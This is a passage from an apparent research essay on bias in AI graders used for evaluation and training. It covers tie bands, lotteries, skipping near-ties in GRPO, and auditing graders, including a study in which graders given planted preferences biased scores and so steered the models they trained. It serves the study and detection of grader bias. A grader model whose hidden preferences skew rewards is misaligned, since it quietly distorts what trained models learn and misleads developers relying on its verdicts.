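| Biased grader's scores define the band, accurate second grader decides inside | 50.0% | 0% |

An independent measure restores fairness between A and B, but the coin tosses lower the quality the user gets by about six times as much as the bias did. A band of two points would also remove the bias and lower quality by only 0.5%. But a developer who knew the size of the bias precisely enough to choose that band could simply subtract it.

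A measure that gave the exact merit of both answers would make the grader unnecessary. The coin toss is more useful when a measure can show that two answers are close but not which is better, as when two programs pass the same number of tests. Errors in the measure restore some of the bias. If it typically misjudges the gap by five points, about a third of the verdicts that the bias flips fall outside the measured band, and A wins 51.3% of the time.

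These figures assume that merit gaps vary smoothly. If many answers are exactly equal in merit, even a band based on the biased grader's scores helps a lot, because a two-point bonus still leaves equal answers within a five-point band.

When a grader gives two answers the same mark, the probabilities it assigned to each possible mark may still help show which answer is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the grader's most likely mark from 1 to 9 with averaging all nine marks, weighted by their probabilities. With the most likely mark, GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. The averages picked the better answer in 72% and 69% of those ties, respectively, compared with 50% expected by chance. Finer marks recover real differences in merit, but they also let a slight bias decide pairs that would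 otherwise tie.

### Lotteries in research funding

Some research funders already settle near-ties by drawing lots. In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the strongest proposals, reject the weakest and draw lots among those in between. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals near the funding cut-off are too close to separate. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a broader version for its Explorer Grants, drawing lots among all proposals that meet a minimum standard.

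A lottery stops reviewers from favouring anyone within the middle group, and saves them from arguing over differences they can't measure. But if the same reviewers decide which proposals enter the draw, their bias could still move one proposal from the lottery into the accepted group, and another from the rejected group into the lottery. A tie band based on a biased grader's own scores has the same problem.

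### Giving no reward for small differences

In training, the equivalent of the coin toss is to give close answers the same reward. A developer who trains on pairs of answers can leave out the pairs that fall inside the band. With GRPO, the developer can skip any group of answers whose marks all lie within five points of each other.

This rule works best in groups of equally good answers, where GRPO magnifies bias most. If the biased grader's bonus is two points and the band is five, such a group produces no training signal under this rule.

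When the answers differ in merit, some of the grader's bias still affects training near the edge of the band. Suppose one answer in a group is four points better than the rest, which are all equal. If it lacks the favoured trait, the group falls within the band and the model learns nothing. If it has the trait, its lead grows to six points, which is outside the band, and the model receives a reward for it. The model therefore learns more often from good answers that have the trait than from good answers that don't.

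The rule also gives no credit for real improvements worth less than five points, and a model may improve through many such small steps. In the example with pairs, the developer would lose about a fifth of the training data.

### Checking the close calls

One way to audit a grader is to change one feature of an answer and have the grader mark it again. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark four documents out of ten for writing quality. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". The 10,944 calls cost about $36. A label typically changed the average mark by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which would matter only when comparing documents of similar quality.

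Effects on some documents were larger than the averages. Claude's name lowered Sonnet's marks by about half a point on two documents and raised them by 0.75 on another, compared with the names of rival models. The average difference across all four documents was only −0.10. An auditor who reports just the average could miss a bias large enough to decide many comparisons.

The result also depended on how the grader received the document. In one exploratory test, adding Claude's name raised Sonnet's mark by 0.69 points when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. An audit should therefore use the same setup as the real grading.

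The main weakness of this method is that the auditor must guess which feature the grader favours. Filenames and formatting are easy to think of, but few auditors would guess that Kim and Choi's animal-loving graders favoured larger or smaller numbers. In 45 of 46 combinations, Kim and Choi could detect the animals' influence on the scores before training, because they had set the preferences themselves and could compare graders with different favourites. An auditor of an ordinary grader has no known unbiased version to compare it with.

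Sending close pairs to a second grader avoids some of the guesswork. Video review does the opposite, correcting clear errors and leaving near-ties alone. In the tie-band example, about 196 of every 1,000 comparisons are within five points on the biased grader's scores. An accurate and unbiased second grader would reverse about 40 of those verdicts, all from A to B. This would correct every verdict the bias flipped, because a two-point bonus can only flip pairs that remain inside the band.

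The reversals also help to identify the bias. A wins about half of the close pairs according to the first grader, which looks fair, but only 30% according to the second. An auditor who doesn't know what the first grader favours can look for a common feature among the answers that won under the first grader but lost under the second. A second grader that makes random errors will also reverse some correct verdicts, so the auditor needs enough pairs to see a pattern. If the second grader shares the first's bias, it will agree with the verdicts that the bias flipped.

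The auditor also needs to find the close pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is difficult when the grader must always name a winner. If its verdicts split 60 to 40, there may be no ties, or half of the verdicts may be ties that it broke 60 to 40. Letting the grader answer "equal" or asking it for scores removes this ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues' method also estimates how uncertain each verdict is, so an auditor can send the most uncertain ones for review. On a set of summaries, this uncertainty was higher where people disagreed more.

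People can act as the second grader, but they are slow and may also disagree with each other about near-ties. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. People may be able to review every close pair when a ranking is based on a few hundred verdicts. During training, however, waiting for them to check a fifth of the comparisons would delay every update, so a developer would have to check a small sample and correct the grader between training runs.
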